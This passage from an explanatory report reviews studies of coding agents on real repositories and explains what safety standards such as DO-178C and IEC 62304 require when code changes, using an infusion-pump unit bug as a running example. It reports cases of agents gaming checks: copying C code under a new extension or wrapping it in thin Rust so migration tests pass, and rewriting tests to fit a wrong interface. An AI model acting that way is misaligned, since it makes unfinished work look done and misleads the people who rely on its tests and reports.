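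They tested five memory systems on 133 hard tasks, which the agent had failed in at least two of three attempts without memory, and on 50 tasks that it usually solved. These are the average success rates:

| Tasks | No memory | Notes from related tasks | Notes from related and unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 133 hard tasks | 35.3% | 39.9% | 38.8% |
| 50 tasks usually solved | 94.0% | 94.9% | 93.5% |

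The 35.3% baseline comes from fresh runs, so the gain on hard tasks is not just the better luck expected on a second try. The best system reached 42.6% with a longer history. If the 50 easier tasks are typical, the average gain across all 344 tasks is only about two points with related history and one point with mixed history.

Memory helps little overall because it also causes failures. The researchers traced 115 failures to notes that had visibly shaped a wrong decision. For instance, the agent would apply an old solution to the wrong component, or keep using it after the evidence pointed against it. On the pump, a note that limits are in µL/min would be right for the delivery rate but disastrous if applied to the total dose limit, which might be in millilitres.

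Notes seldom helped the agent find the right files, which it mostly did without them, but they did help it choose the right lines within those files. When given the full records of its earlier runs instead of notes, the agent needed about a third fewer steps than without memory. But on the hard tasks it had to process three to six times as much input, and its success rate rose only to 39.6% at best.

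*VibeMemBench* (2026) covers 111 tasks from 90 repositories and also finds that existing memory systems add little. In 11 of 12 pairings of a model and a memory system, the agent did no better than without memory. *VibeMemBench* concludes that the projects' histories contain useful experience but that current systems fail to deliver it to the agent.

### Developers who knew their code

If unwritten knowledge matters, AI tools should help least where the programmer already has a lot of it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial, run for METR, of 16 developers working on projects they knew well. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years and made 1,500 commits, or recorded changes. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

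The developers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, which took two hours on average. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted savings of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

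The researchers examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Two of the five were that the developers knew their code very well and that the AI lacked their undocumented knowledge. One developer said the model did not know about an odd case of backwards compatibility that made a particular line necessary, and that this was very hard to explain. AI slowed the developers more on the kinds of task they knew best. It could help with unfamiliar work, and one developer learned from Cursor that the project had a particular testing function.

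The trial does not show how many of the 19 points came from repository knowledge. The researchers collected familiarity ratings for only about half the tasks, and they warn that their sample is too small for firm conclusions about subgroups. They also found evidence for three other causes: excessive optimism about AI, the size and complexity of the projects, and unreliable output (developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions). The trial had no comparison group of newcomers to the same projects, who might have benefited from AI.

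METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents, and cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that by then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks that would have gained most from AI.

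Even so, the estimated effect changed from a slowdown to a speedup. Ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and Becker and colleagues consider the data only very weak evidence of the speedup's size. They think AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before. TFD's reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This supports the suspicion that the missing tasks lowered the estimated speedup.

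The 19% slowdown is therefore a finding about the tools of early 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, even within 2026. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6. They all worked on speeding up the same script, so the pilot does not test whether knowing a repository still reduces the benefit of AI.

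People's own estimates are much higher. In a METR (2026) survey, the median estimate was a threefold increase in speed, but the first trial showed that people can be wrong even about whether they got faster or slower.

Company data suggest that knowledge of the code still limits what agents can contribute. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed records of coding activity, tasks and meetings from 718 firms. Coding assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry over into finished software. With agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. During review, people who know the system check each patch against that knowledge, so their work grows as agents write more patches.

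## Making a change that does not break the rest

A change to one part of a program often requires changes in others, and even an agent that understands the program can miss some of them. *StateHarness* (2026), which describes a harness that tracks these effects, lists callers (code that uses the edited function), tests, documentation and configuration among the things a local edit can affect. Even a trivial change can require many edits. *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (2026) describes a pull request in which a new identifier for one model required edits to 24 instruction files.

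### One change in four places

Suppose the infusion pump now has a correct cap, which compares the rate with the limit in µL/min just before the motor. Suppose also that the alarm message shows the nurse the capped rate, which the alarm module converts back to mL/h. To end the confusion over units, an engineer asks an agent to make the motor driver accept mL/h. Three other parts have to change too:

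- The conversion step must stop multiplying the nurse's entry by 16.67.
- The configuration file must store the limit as 100 instead of 1,667.
- The alarm module must stop dividing the capped rate by 16.67.

The table shows what the pump does if the agent works in this order and stops early. All rates are in mL/h, and we assume the motor is fast enough to reach them.

| Parts changed so far | Delivered when the nurse enters 80 | Delivered when the nurse enters 250 | Rate in the alarm message at 250 |
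|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Driver | 1,333 | 1,667 | 100 |
| Driver, conversion | 80 | 250 | No alarm |
| Driver, conversion, configuration | 80 | 100 | 6 |
| All four | 80 | 100 | 100 |

The pump was safe before the agent touched it, and every partly changed version is worse. The version with two parts changed is especially easy to mistake for a correct one, because it works at ordinary rates but no longer caps the rate. A compiler would accept all five versions, since each rate is just a number. It could catch the unit mix-up only if the programmers had given each unit its own data type.

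Programmers can avoid dangerous halfway states by adding a new mL/h function beside the old one, switching the rest of the program to it one part at a time, and deleting the old function last. If they stop early, the program has some clutter but still works.

The tests have to change as well. A test that enters 80 mL/h and expects the driver to receive 1,333 should fail after a correct change, because the driver should now receive 80. An agent that treats every failing test as its own mistake would undo the correct change, but if it rewrote every failing test to pass, the tests would no longer catch its real mistakes.

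### Stopping partway

Many products are split across several repositories, which makes it easier to leave a change unfinished. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 120 real bug fixes and features that each required changes in at least two repositories. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the best of seven model-harness pairings, got at least one repository right in 83% of tasks but all of them right in only 42.5%. The other pairings got every repository right in 11% to 38% of tasks.

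Wang and colleagues read the records of the best pairing's 69 failures. In 59% of them, the agent had changed every repository it needed to, but the result was wrong. In 38%, it had missed that some repository needed a change. For example, it added a feature to the Go version of a library when the request also covered the Python and Ruby versions. In the remaining 3%, it had recognised that a change was needed but had not made it, a failure that was far more common with Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 52%.

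Agents can also make the parts consistent with each other but not with the request. In one task, a program had to send structured information about an error to another program. The agent made both programs use plain text and wrote tests that expected it, so its own tests passed.

Giving the agent a separate run for each repository helped mainly with repositories it had forgotten to edit. Of the repositories that failed when one run covered them all, separate runs fixed 60% of those the agent had never edited but only 9% of those it had edited incorrectly. Separate runs raised success on bug fixes from 34% to 45% but lowered it on features from 43% to 32%, perhaps because the agent could no longer compare related code. They also used three times as many model requests.

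Agents fail more often on larger changes within a single repository too. *RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 115 real version upgrades that changed a median of 51 files. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, completing 39% of the upgrades and earning 69% of the available credit on average. Its success rate fell from 48% to 19% as the number of files grew. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5 solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified but 21% of a benchmark whose tasks change 21 files on average.

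Bigger changes also require more work of every kind, so these results do not show how much of the drop comes from the difficulty of keeping the files consistent.

### Losing a correct fix

Agents sometimes write the right code and then destroy it. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16,758 recorded runs, from seven models in three harnesses, with each project's own fix. Its method, TRAJEVAL, records which files an agent opened, which functions it saw and which it changed, then checks how much of the real fix each of these covers.

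In two of the harnesses, SWE-agent and OpenHands, 60% to 69% of the five stronger models' failures on SWE-bench Verified came after the agent had edited at least half of the right functions. On a second benchmark, which covers four programming languages, the share in SWE-agent was only 21% to 33%, because agents more often failed to find or read the right code. Contamination in SWE-bench may explain part of the difference.

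Kim and colleagues then sorted 914 of the failures in which the agent had edited the right functions. They classed 40% as coherence collapse, in which the agent reached the right code and then lost its progress. (Coherence debt is a separate measure that counts missing facts.) In 266 of the coherence collapse runs, the agent edited the right file at least three times, but none of the edits survived. In 97, it wrote something close to the real fix and later overwrote or spoiled it.

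In one of those 97, Qwen3-32B had to stop Django from checking the length of text fields that have no maximum length. At step 34 it made exactly the change Django's developers had made. At step 48 it tried to make the same change again, but replaced a longer passage and deleted a line the field needed. Its final patch contained no source-code changes.

The share of spoiled fixes stayed at about 10% regardless of run length, so long runs do not explain them. Repeated, fruitless editing, by contrast, rose from 10.5% of failures in the shortest quarter of runs to 52.9% in the longest, though agents may have run longer because they were stuck.

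The label "close to the real fix" depends partly on shared words, so it is weaker evidence than an exact match. Only 30 of the 97 came very close to the developers' change, and five matched it exactly. All five passed the full set of tests when the researchers resubmitted them.

An agent could save any version that passes the tests so that a later edit can't destroy it, but it would first have to write a good test for the bug. The project's existing tests usually pass on the unrepaired code as well, so they can't identify the version with the fix. Saving passing versions would have rescued the five exact fixes, but the researchers confirmed those with the benchmark's hidden tests, which the agent can't run.

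### Passing the tests with the old code

Some changes are supposed to leave a program's behaviour unchanged. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 migrations, each moving a whole project to a different technology, for instance by rewriting a C library in Rust. The original program passes every test of behaviour, so an agent that hands it back untouched gets full marks on those tests.

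The researchers therefore judged each submission in three stages. A language model checked that the old technology was really gone. Fixed tests, 130,118 across all the tasks, compared the program's behaviour with the original's. Finally, six other agents had an hour each to find an input that the original handled correctly and the new version did not. Eight models made 520 attempts:

| Outcome | Runs |
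|---|---|
| Not migrated, and failed some fixed tests | 150 |
| Not migrated, but passed every fixed test | 30 |
| Migrated, but failed some fixed tests | 252 |
| Migrated and passed every fixed test, but an agent found a difference | 60 |
| Accepted | 28 |

Hong and colleagues call the second outcome "Blindness" because the tests don't detect that the work was never done. Some agents copied the C code into a file with a new extension, or wrapped it in a thin layer of Rust that passed every call to the old code. Less blatantly, five of the 30 runs produced real Rust that followed the original line by line, without gaining the memory safety that was the point of the migration. The model that judged the migrations was somewhat stricter than human reviewers, so the count of 30 may be slightly too high.

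Breaking something was a much more common failure. Of the 340 runs that did migrate, 58% passed at least 99% of the fixed tests, but only 26% passed all of them. When agents moved a website from one framework to another, four models failed the same test out of 21,769. The home page no longer led to its old address, which would break users' bookmarks.

### Many changes in a row

Codebases go through thousands of changes, each starting from the code the last one left. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents built 36 programs from scratch and extended them over a total of 196 stages. Each stage described only what the program should do, so the agents chose the internal design and had to build on it in later stages.

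The researchers measured two kinds of decline. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in a few overgrown functions. Its starting point is cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and rises with every branch or loop. Each function gets a mass:

mass = CC × √(lines of code)

erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) ÷ (total mass of all functions)

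Suppose a program has ten functions with a CC of 5 and 16 lines each. Each has a mass of 5 × 4 = 20, for a total of 200. If an agent keeps adding special cases to an eleventh function until it has a CC of 20 and 100 lines, that function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200, and the program's erosion is 0.5.

The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

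Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program, the main function Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. No model completed any of the 36 programs without failing a test at some stage. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for the projects. Human code declines too, but more slowly, and erosion rose over time in 53% of the projects. The comparison is rough because a stage usually adds more than a single commit does in a mature project, and because the researchers chose which wasteful patterns to count with agents' habits in mind.

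Telling models to avoid wordy and overcomplicated code lowered erosion by 34% to 58%, depending on the model. But the code still got worse from stage to stage in most cases, and GPT-5.5 passed fewer stages with the instructions (9.2%) than without them.

It is less clear that messy code makes an agent's next task harder. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same tasks twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of the agent's own (*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*). The agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower on their own code. But the disadvantage disappeared when their earlier changes had passed all the tests and the next task was not already done.

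Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found a similar result with chains of 20 requests drawn from 140 projects. When the earlier work was correct, agents did nearly as well on their own code as on the developers' code, within four points. When an earlier request had failed unnoticed, the next one failed about twice as often. The agents started each request afresh, were not told about earlier failures, and rarely found the old mistakes.

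Ten recent models completed 66% to 84% of the requests but finished only 51% of the chains with every test passing. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, finishing 67% of them, but it broke a working test at some point in 23% of its attempts.

These two studies suggest that undetected errors do more harm than untidy code, at least in the short term. Half the projects Pan and colleagues used had fewer than 1,750 lines, and each project went through only three changes. Untidy code could do more harm in a large system after years of edits, particularly to the people who review it.

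### What tests miss, and which checks help

Tests catch only the mistakes somebody thought to check for, and an agent's own tests tend to reflect its assumptions. *TensorBench* (2026) found that between 44% and 65% of agents' failures, depending on the agent, broke at least one existing test. In 19 of Codex 5.5's failures, all the tests it had written passed but an existing test broke. Running the project's full test suite would have exposed these failures.

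**Compiling after each step** catches misspelled names, missing imports and mismatched data types. *PROBE* (2026) found that compiler messages helped small models fix such errors, but that logic errors were much harder to fix. The gain is probably smaller for strong models. In the version upgrades studied by Xu and colleagues, 58% of Claude Opus 4.6's failed subtasks involved code that compiled but behaved incorrectly, while weaker models more often produced code that didn't compile.

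Findings from an outside analysis tool can help an agent when they point to a specific fault. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested agents on 25 pull requests that broke a project's rules. When Claude Fable received such findings, the share of its runs that ended in a working repair rose from 45% to 93%. A repair counted only if it compiled and did not remove the feature that caused the problem.

**Impact analysis** means working out what a change could affect before making it. The harness in *StateHarness* searches for affected code when an agent is about to change how other code calls a function. The agent must then update each place the search finds or record why it needs no change. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) gave agents a map showing which tests depend on which code, and the rate of regressions fell from 6.08% to 1.82%. Telling agents to write tests first, without the map,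 raised the rate to 9.94%. The study used two small models and at most 100 tasks per model, so these figures are uncertain.

How well **separate review** works depends heavily on the information the reviewer has. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether a finished piece of code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. When agents learned from a reliable outside check that a request had failed, and got one chance to repair it, they finished 59% of the chains instead of 51%. But the repairs also increased, by 3 to 9 points, the share of chains in which a working test broke.

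The reviewing agents used by Hong and colleagues did much better, finding a fault in 60 of the 88 migrations that had passed every fixed test. They could run the original program alongside the new one, and an objection counted only if they backed it with a test that passed on the original program and failed on the new one.

The same method would work for the pump's change of unit, because the new version can be checked against the old one. Running both at every rate from 0 to 300 mL/h, and comparing the motor's speed and the alarm message, would expose all three half-finished versions. The comparison would not have exposed the faulty cap in the agent's original patch, because at 250 mL/h the pump delivered the same amount before and after that patch, when it should have delivered less.

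## What safety standards ask of anyone who changes code

Running the old and new versions of the pump side by side would expose a half-finished change of unit, and for most software that would be enough. A company that makes real infusion pumps must also keep a written record of what the change was for, what else it could affect and how engineers checked it. The same goes for other safety-critical software, meaning software whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage.

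### Four standards

Four widely used standards set out what that record has to contain.

| Standard | What it covers | Grades, from least to most demanding |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Software in civil aircraft | Level E to level A |
| ISO 26262 | Electrical and electronic systems in mass-produced road vehicles | ASIL A to ASIL D |
| IEC 62304 | Medical device software | Class A to class C |
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in general, such as those that shut down industrial plants | SIL 1 to SIL 4 |

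The grade depends on how much harm a failure could do. Software whose failure could bring down an airliner is level A, and the pump's software, which could deliver a fatal overdose, would be class C. Class A is the least strict grade for medical devices, whereas level A is the strictest for aircraft.

The standards change slowly. DO-178C dates from 2011, and IEC 62304 from 2006, with an amendment in 2015. The Johner Institute, which follows medical device regulation, thinks a second edition of IEC 62304 may not appear until 2029. IEC 61508 is closer to an update. Voting on the third edition of its software part closed on 13 November 2026, and according to IEC (2026) the new text adds requirements on regression testing and rules for the tools developers use.

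*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes DO-178C as an acceptable way to show that software meets the regulations, but not the only way, so a company can in principle choose another. A company that chooses DO-178C must follow it in full. The standard sets objectives, suggests activities for meeting them and describes the evidence that shows the company has met them.

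### From a requirement to a test

DO-178C has the most detailed published guidance, so suppose that the pump's cap on the delivery rate were level A flight software. Engineers would have to link four things:

1. **Requirement.** The pump never delivers more than the configured maximum, and it alerts the nurse when it applies the cap.
2. **Design.** Just before the motor, the software compares the rate in µL/min with the limit in µL/min. If the rate is higher, it sends the limit to the motor and sets the alarm flag.
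3. **Code.** Two lines do this.
4. **Tests.** An entry of 80 mL/h gives 1,333 µL/min and no alarm. An entry of 250 mL/h gives 1,667 µL/min and an alarm.

These links are called traceability. Engineers follow them from requirements to code to find unfinished work, and from code back to requirements to find code that does something nobody asked for.

The tests must come from the requirements, not the code. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide to the previous version of the standard, explains that people who write tests from the code tend to treat whatever the code does as correct. A tester who reads `min(rate, limit)` and sees a limit of 1,667 might enter 2,000, see the pump cap it at 1,667 and record a pass. A tester who reads the requirement would enter 250 and find the overdose. The tests must also cover abnormal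 input, such as a blank or negative rate.

### What else the change affects

Before engineers modify approved software, they carry out a change impact analysis. The FAA's guidance for software approved under older versions of the standard calls for this analysis to cover the extent of the modification, its effects, and the checks needed to show that the software still does its job. The engineers then carry out those checks and summarise the analysis in their certification documents.

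For the change that made the motor driver accept mL/h, the analysis would have to name the three other parts that must change with it and the tests that expect the old numbers. An engineer who listed them all before starting would be much less likely to stop with two parts changed and the cap disabled.

IEC 62304, which would govern a real pump, has similar clauses on analysing modifications, managing the risks they bring and controlling changes. It is less prescriptive than DO-178C about how thoroughly tests must exercise the code.

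DO-178C also requires independent checks, with more of them at the stricter levels. For example, someone other than the author of the code has to confirm that it matches the design. An author who believes the limit is in mL/h will probably still believe it when rereading the patch. According to IEC, the first part of the new edition of IEC 61508 also introduces requirements on how independent the people who do such checks must be, and more detailed requirements on their competence.

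### How much of the code the tests reach

After the tests have run, engineers measure which parts of the code they exercised. This is structural coverage, and DO-178C keeps the three measures that Hayhurst and colleagues describe for its predecessor:

- **Statement coverage** (levels A to C): the tests run every statement at least once.
- **Decision coverage** (levels A and B): every decision, such as the test in an `if` statement, comes out both true and false.
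- **Modified condition/decision coverage**, or MC/DC (level A only): every condition inside a decision changes the outcome on its own.

These measures can reveal code that no requirement calls for. Suppose a programmer leaves in a service mode that lifts the pump's cap. No requirement mentions it, so no test turns it on, and all the tests pass. But the coverage report shows lines that never ran, and somebody has to explain them.

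The difference between the three measures is easiest to see in a decision with three conditions. Here the pump stops its motor if it is running and there is either air in the line or an open door:

```python
if running and (air_in_line or door_open):
    stop_motor()
```

Three true-or-false conditions have 2³ = 8 combinations. MC/DC needs only four of them:

| Test | `running` | `air_in_line` | `door_open` | Does the code stop the motor? |
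|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in `running` and have different outcomes, so `running` affects the outcome on its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for `air_in_line`, and tests 3 and 4 for `door_open`.

Test 1 alone would give statement coverage, and tests 1 and 3 together would give decision coverage. If the programmer forgot `door_open`, tests 1 and 3 would still pass and the pump would keep running with its door open, but test 4 would catch the mistake.

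A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC and 2ⁿ to cover every combination. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a count of about 20,000 logical expressions in level A software from five aircraft systems. About four-fifths had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. With 36 conditions, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while trying every combination at 100 tests a second would take almost 22 years. NASA's software engineering handbook advises rewriting such requirements more simply where possible.

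MC/DC is expensive, and critics have long doubted whether it finds enough faults to justify the cost. The tests it requires also depend on how the programmer writes the code. The line `min(rate, limit)` contains no visible decision, so a single test at 80 mL/h covers it, even though the cap doesn't apply in that test. If the programmer wrote the same comparison as an `if` statement, MC/DC would also require a test in which the cap applies. The tester with an entry of 2,000 would satisfy even that rule and still miss the overdose, because coverage shows only which code the tests ran, not whether their expected results matched the requirement.

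### When the tool needs checking too

An error in a compiler, test runner or coverage analyser can put a fault into the software or hide one. Tool qualification means producing evidence that a tool is reliable enough for the way the team uses it. DO-178C requires it when a tool replaces or automates part of the process and nobody verifies its output in the usual way.

Tool qualification has five levels, of which TQL-1 is the strictest. Under the FAA's table, a tool whose output becomes part of the software needs TQL-1 for level A software, TQL-2 for level B, TQL-3 for level C and TQL-4 for level D. A tool that only checks the software can at worst miss a fault, so it needs TQL-4 or TQL-5.

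A code-producing tool needs qualification only if the team wants to rely on its code without the normal checks. Compilers produce code too, but teams usually test the compiled program instead of qualifying the compiler. Likewise, a team could let an unqualified coding agent write level A code if people traced, reviewed and tested the patch as if a colleague had written it. The agent would save time on writing the code but not on checking it. If the team wanted to skip the review because the agent is usually right, the agent would need qualification at TQL-1. An agent that replaced a human reviewer would need qualification as a checking tool.

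Present-day language models seem unlikely to meet TQL-1. The standard for tools has its own objectives, activities and records, and at the top level these are about as demanding as those for level A software. Engineers can trace a conventional code generator's behaviour to its requirements and design, but a model's behaviour comes from training, and nobody can identify the part of the model that implements a given requirement. The FAA also expects an impact analysis when a qualified tool or its operating environment changes, so every new version of the model would have to be assessed again.

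### Why passing tests is not enough

It might seem simpler to skip the paperwork and test the software, or the agent, until nobody could doubt it. The arithmetic is against this. If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

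(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After *n* trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0.

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks on safety-critical code without a harmful mistake. Its rate of harmful mistakes is then probably below 0.3%. If a manufacturer accepts 500 of its changes a year, those could still include one or two harmful ones. This estimate assumes that the trials are independent, that future tasks resemble past ones and that somebody would have noticed every mistake. Agents' failures tend to cluster, so 1,000 tasks may be equivalent to far fewer independent trials.

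The targets for the most critical systems are much lower. A common one in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this is not excessive because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

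By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a system meets this target takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years on one copy. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, set a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion flights of ten hours each. They calculated that one copy would run an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, so testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

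Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking how long a system will keep working, given that it has worked so far. For someone with no other knowledge of the system, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* after *t*₀ hours without failure is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a one-half chance of running another 1,000 without failure. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, a tester needs to have seen a billion already.

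Computing power is much cheaper than in 1993, which weakens the argument a little. A manufacturer that simulated a million pumps at once could reach 3 billion hours in 125 days. But the simulated nurses would have to enter the rates that real nurses enter, including mistakes, and a program would have to check whether each delivery was correct. If that program's developers also believed that the limit was 1,667 mL/h, it would mark the overdose as correct throughout the 3 billion hours.

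Hours of safe operation before a software change provide little evidence that the new version is safe. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. The half-finished change of unit, for instance, made a safe pump dangerous. Testers would have to start counting safe hours again after each change, unless they had good reason to believe that the change could not affect the rest of the program. A change impact analysis is supposed to supply that reason.

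The standards therefore rely mainly on how engineers developed the software and on evidence about the code itself. DO-178C, as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as defect counts because the available methods did not give results that deserved confidence. IEC 61508 does recommend statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4, but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. Under IEC 62304, a manufacturer choosing a safety class must assume that the software will fail, so it cannot get a lighter class by arguing that bugs are unlikely.

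Evidence about the code can rule out an error even in cases that no one tested. A reviewer who establishes that both numbers in the comparison are in µL/min has ruled out a unit mix-up at every rate. But the reviewer can be wrong, and even a mathematical proof covers only a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may leave something out.

A good process doesn't prove a tiny failure rate either. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method whose first *n* products all met their reliability target. With no other information, the chance that the next one will too is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After 20 successes this is 21/22, which leaves a 4.5% chance that the next product falls short. They conclude that a company's record with a method supports only modest claims. Following a standard makes dangerous mistakes less likely and easier to find, but nobody can say by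 how much.

### The repository work behind each requirement

Each of these duties depends on work that programmers and agents also do in ordinary repositories. For the pump's cap, they match up like this:

| What the standards require | What someone has to establish for the pump | Step of repository work |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the requirement to code | Which lines handle the rate, the limit and the alarm? | Finding the code that matters |
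| Write down the design | What unit is the 1,667 in? | Having the needed facts |
| Check the code against the design | Are both numbers in the same unit when the code compares them? | Working out how the parts fit together |
| State the full requirement | May a doctor exceed 100 mL/h in an emergency? | Knowing what nobody wrote in the code |
| Analyse the impact of the change | Do the alarm message and the existing tests still agree with the motor driver? | Changing one part without breaking others |
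| Test from requirements and measure coverage | Has any test made the cap apply at the right rate? | Checking the finished change |
| Review independently | Does someone who did not write the patch reach the same answers? | All of the above, done again |

A record can look complete when it isn't. If the search missed the alarm module, the impact analysis will leave it out, and a reviewer will notice the omission only if they know the system well enough.

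Good records could also make an agent's work easier. In a codebase with up-to-date traces, the requirement for the cap links to the motor driver, and the design gives the unit. Most open-source projects have no such records. The benefit disappears if the same agent writes the requirement, the code and the tests, because a wrong guess about the unit would appear in all three.

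## Using coding agents on safety-critical software

Companies have begun trying coding agents on software that must meet these standards. Most published tests cover the easier task of writing one function or a small new program from a clear description. There seem to be no published measurements of how often agents succeed at changing certified aircraft, railway or medical-device software, so the available evidence is indirect.

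### Tests on embedded and automotive code

Embedded software, such as the pump's motor driver, runs on a small computer inside a device. An agent can compile it on an ordinary machine but usually can't see what it does with the sensors and motors. In *EmbedGym*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built a simulator to show this and gave eight models 598 programming tasks for four types of small processor.

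When agents had only a compiler to check their work, 99.7% of their programs compiled, but a fifth of those failed hidden tests on the simulated hardware. One program had to switch a light sensor between ultraviolet and ordinary light. The agent set the wrong mode, so the ultraviolet reading was always zero. A working sensor also reads zero indoors, so the error was not apparent until the agent could increase the simulated ultraviolet light.

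Letting agents read the program's printed output barely helped. They repaired 7.1% of the programs but broke 6.1% that had worked, because the simulated sensors never changed and the output was misleading. When agents could also change the sensor readings and press buttons, the pass rate rose from about 80% to 89.1%. The simulator's results matched those of physical hardware on 98.3% of the programs the researchers checked.

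The tasks in *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) include explicit safety rules. Agents wrote five small controllers, the simplest of which runs a pump that fills a tank. This controller must switch the pump on below a level of 30 and off above 80, and change nothing in between. It must also switch the pump off if the sensor data is garbled or more than a second old.

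In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 passed the hidden tests in 14 of 15 runs, and the next best model passed in 9. With so few runs, GPT-5.4's true success rate could be from about 70% to 99%. The written brief contained every rule, so the agents didn't have to discover any. An agent could still wrongly conclude that its code was correct if it tested the two thresholds but forgot the rule for levels between them.

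Car makers also require code to follow rules such as MISRA C, which restricts the use of error-prone parts of the C language. Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, had models rewrite 822 functions from the production code of AUMOVIO, a car-parts supplier. The models saw each function's requirements and the interfaces it uses. Simple pattern matching then counted violations of rules inspired by industry standards:

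| Author of the code | Violations of coding rules per C function | Violations of coding rules per C++ function |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 1.22 | 1.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.80 | 2.61 |
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 0.84 |

The models' C code looks cleaner than code already in cars, but the researchers don't believe it is better. The models make every function check that the data it receives exists. Engineers often leave this check out because they know the calling code has already made it, which models can't tell by pattern matching. The extra checks make the program larger and slower. They also create branches that no test can reach, which someone would have to explain under DO-178C's coverage rules.

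The researchers did not test whether any of the functions worked. Both models in the table date from 2025, and newer ones probably follow such rules better. Models could already repair some violations when told which rule the code broke. In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT fixed every violation of the two rules its code had broken, while Google's Gemini fixed about half of its violations of the same rules.

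### What regulators have published

Most of the documents regulators have published on AI concern AI that runs inside a product, such as a system that assists a pilot. In June 2026 the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), invited comments on a new issue of its concept paper on AI, which extends to systems that operate with nobody present. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes how the agency plans to develop methods for assuring that AI in aviation is safe. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, has issued guidance on AI functions in devices.

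A pump can run code written by an agent without containing any AI, so these documents mostly don't apply to it. The FAA and FDA seem to have no guidance specifically on product code written by AI. The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) covers only the agency's own employees and contractors.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) suggests that an AI tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on it without those checks, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The paper discusses AI tools in general and does not mention coding agents, but the principle is the same as in DO-178C.

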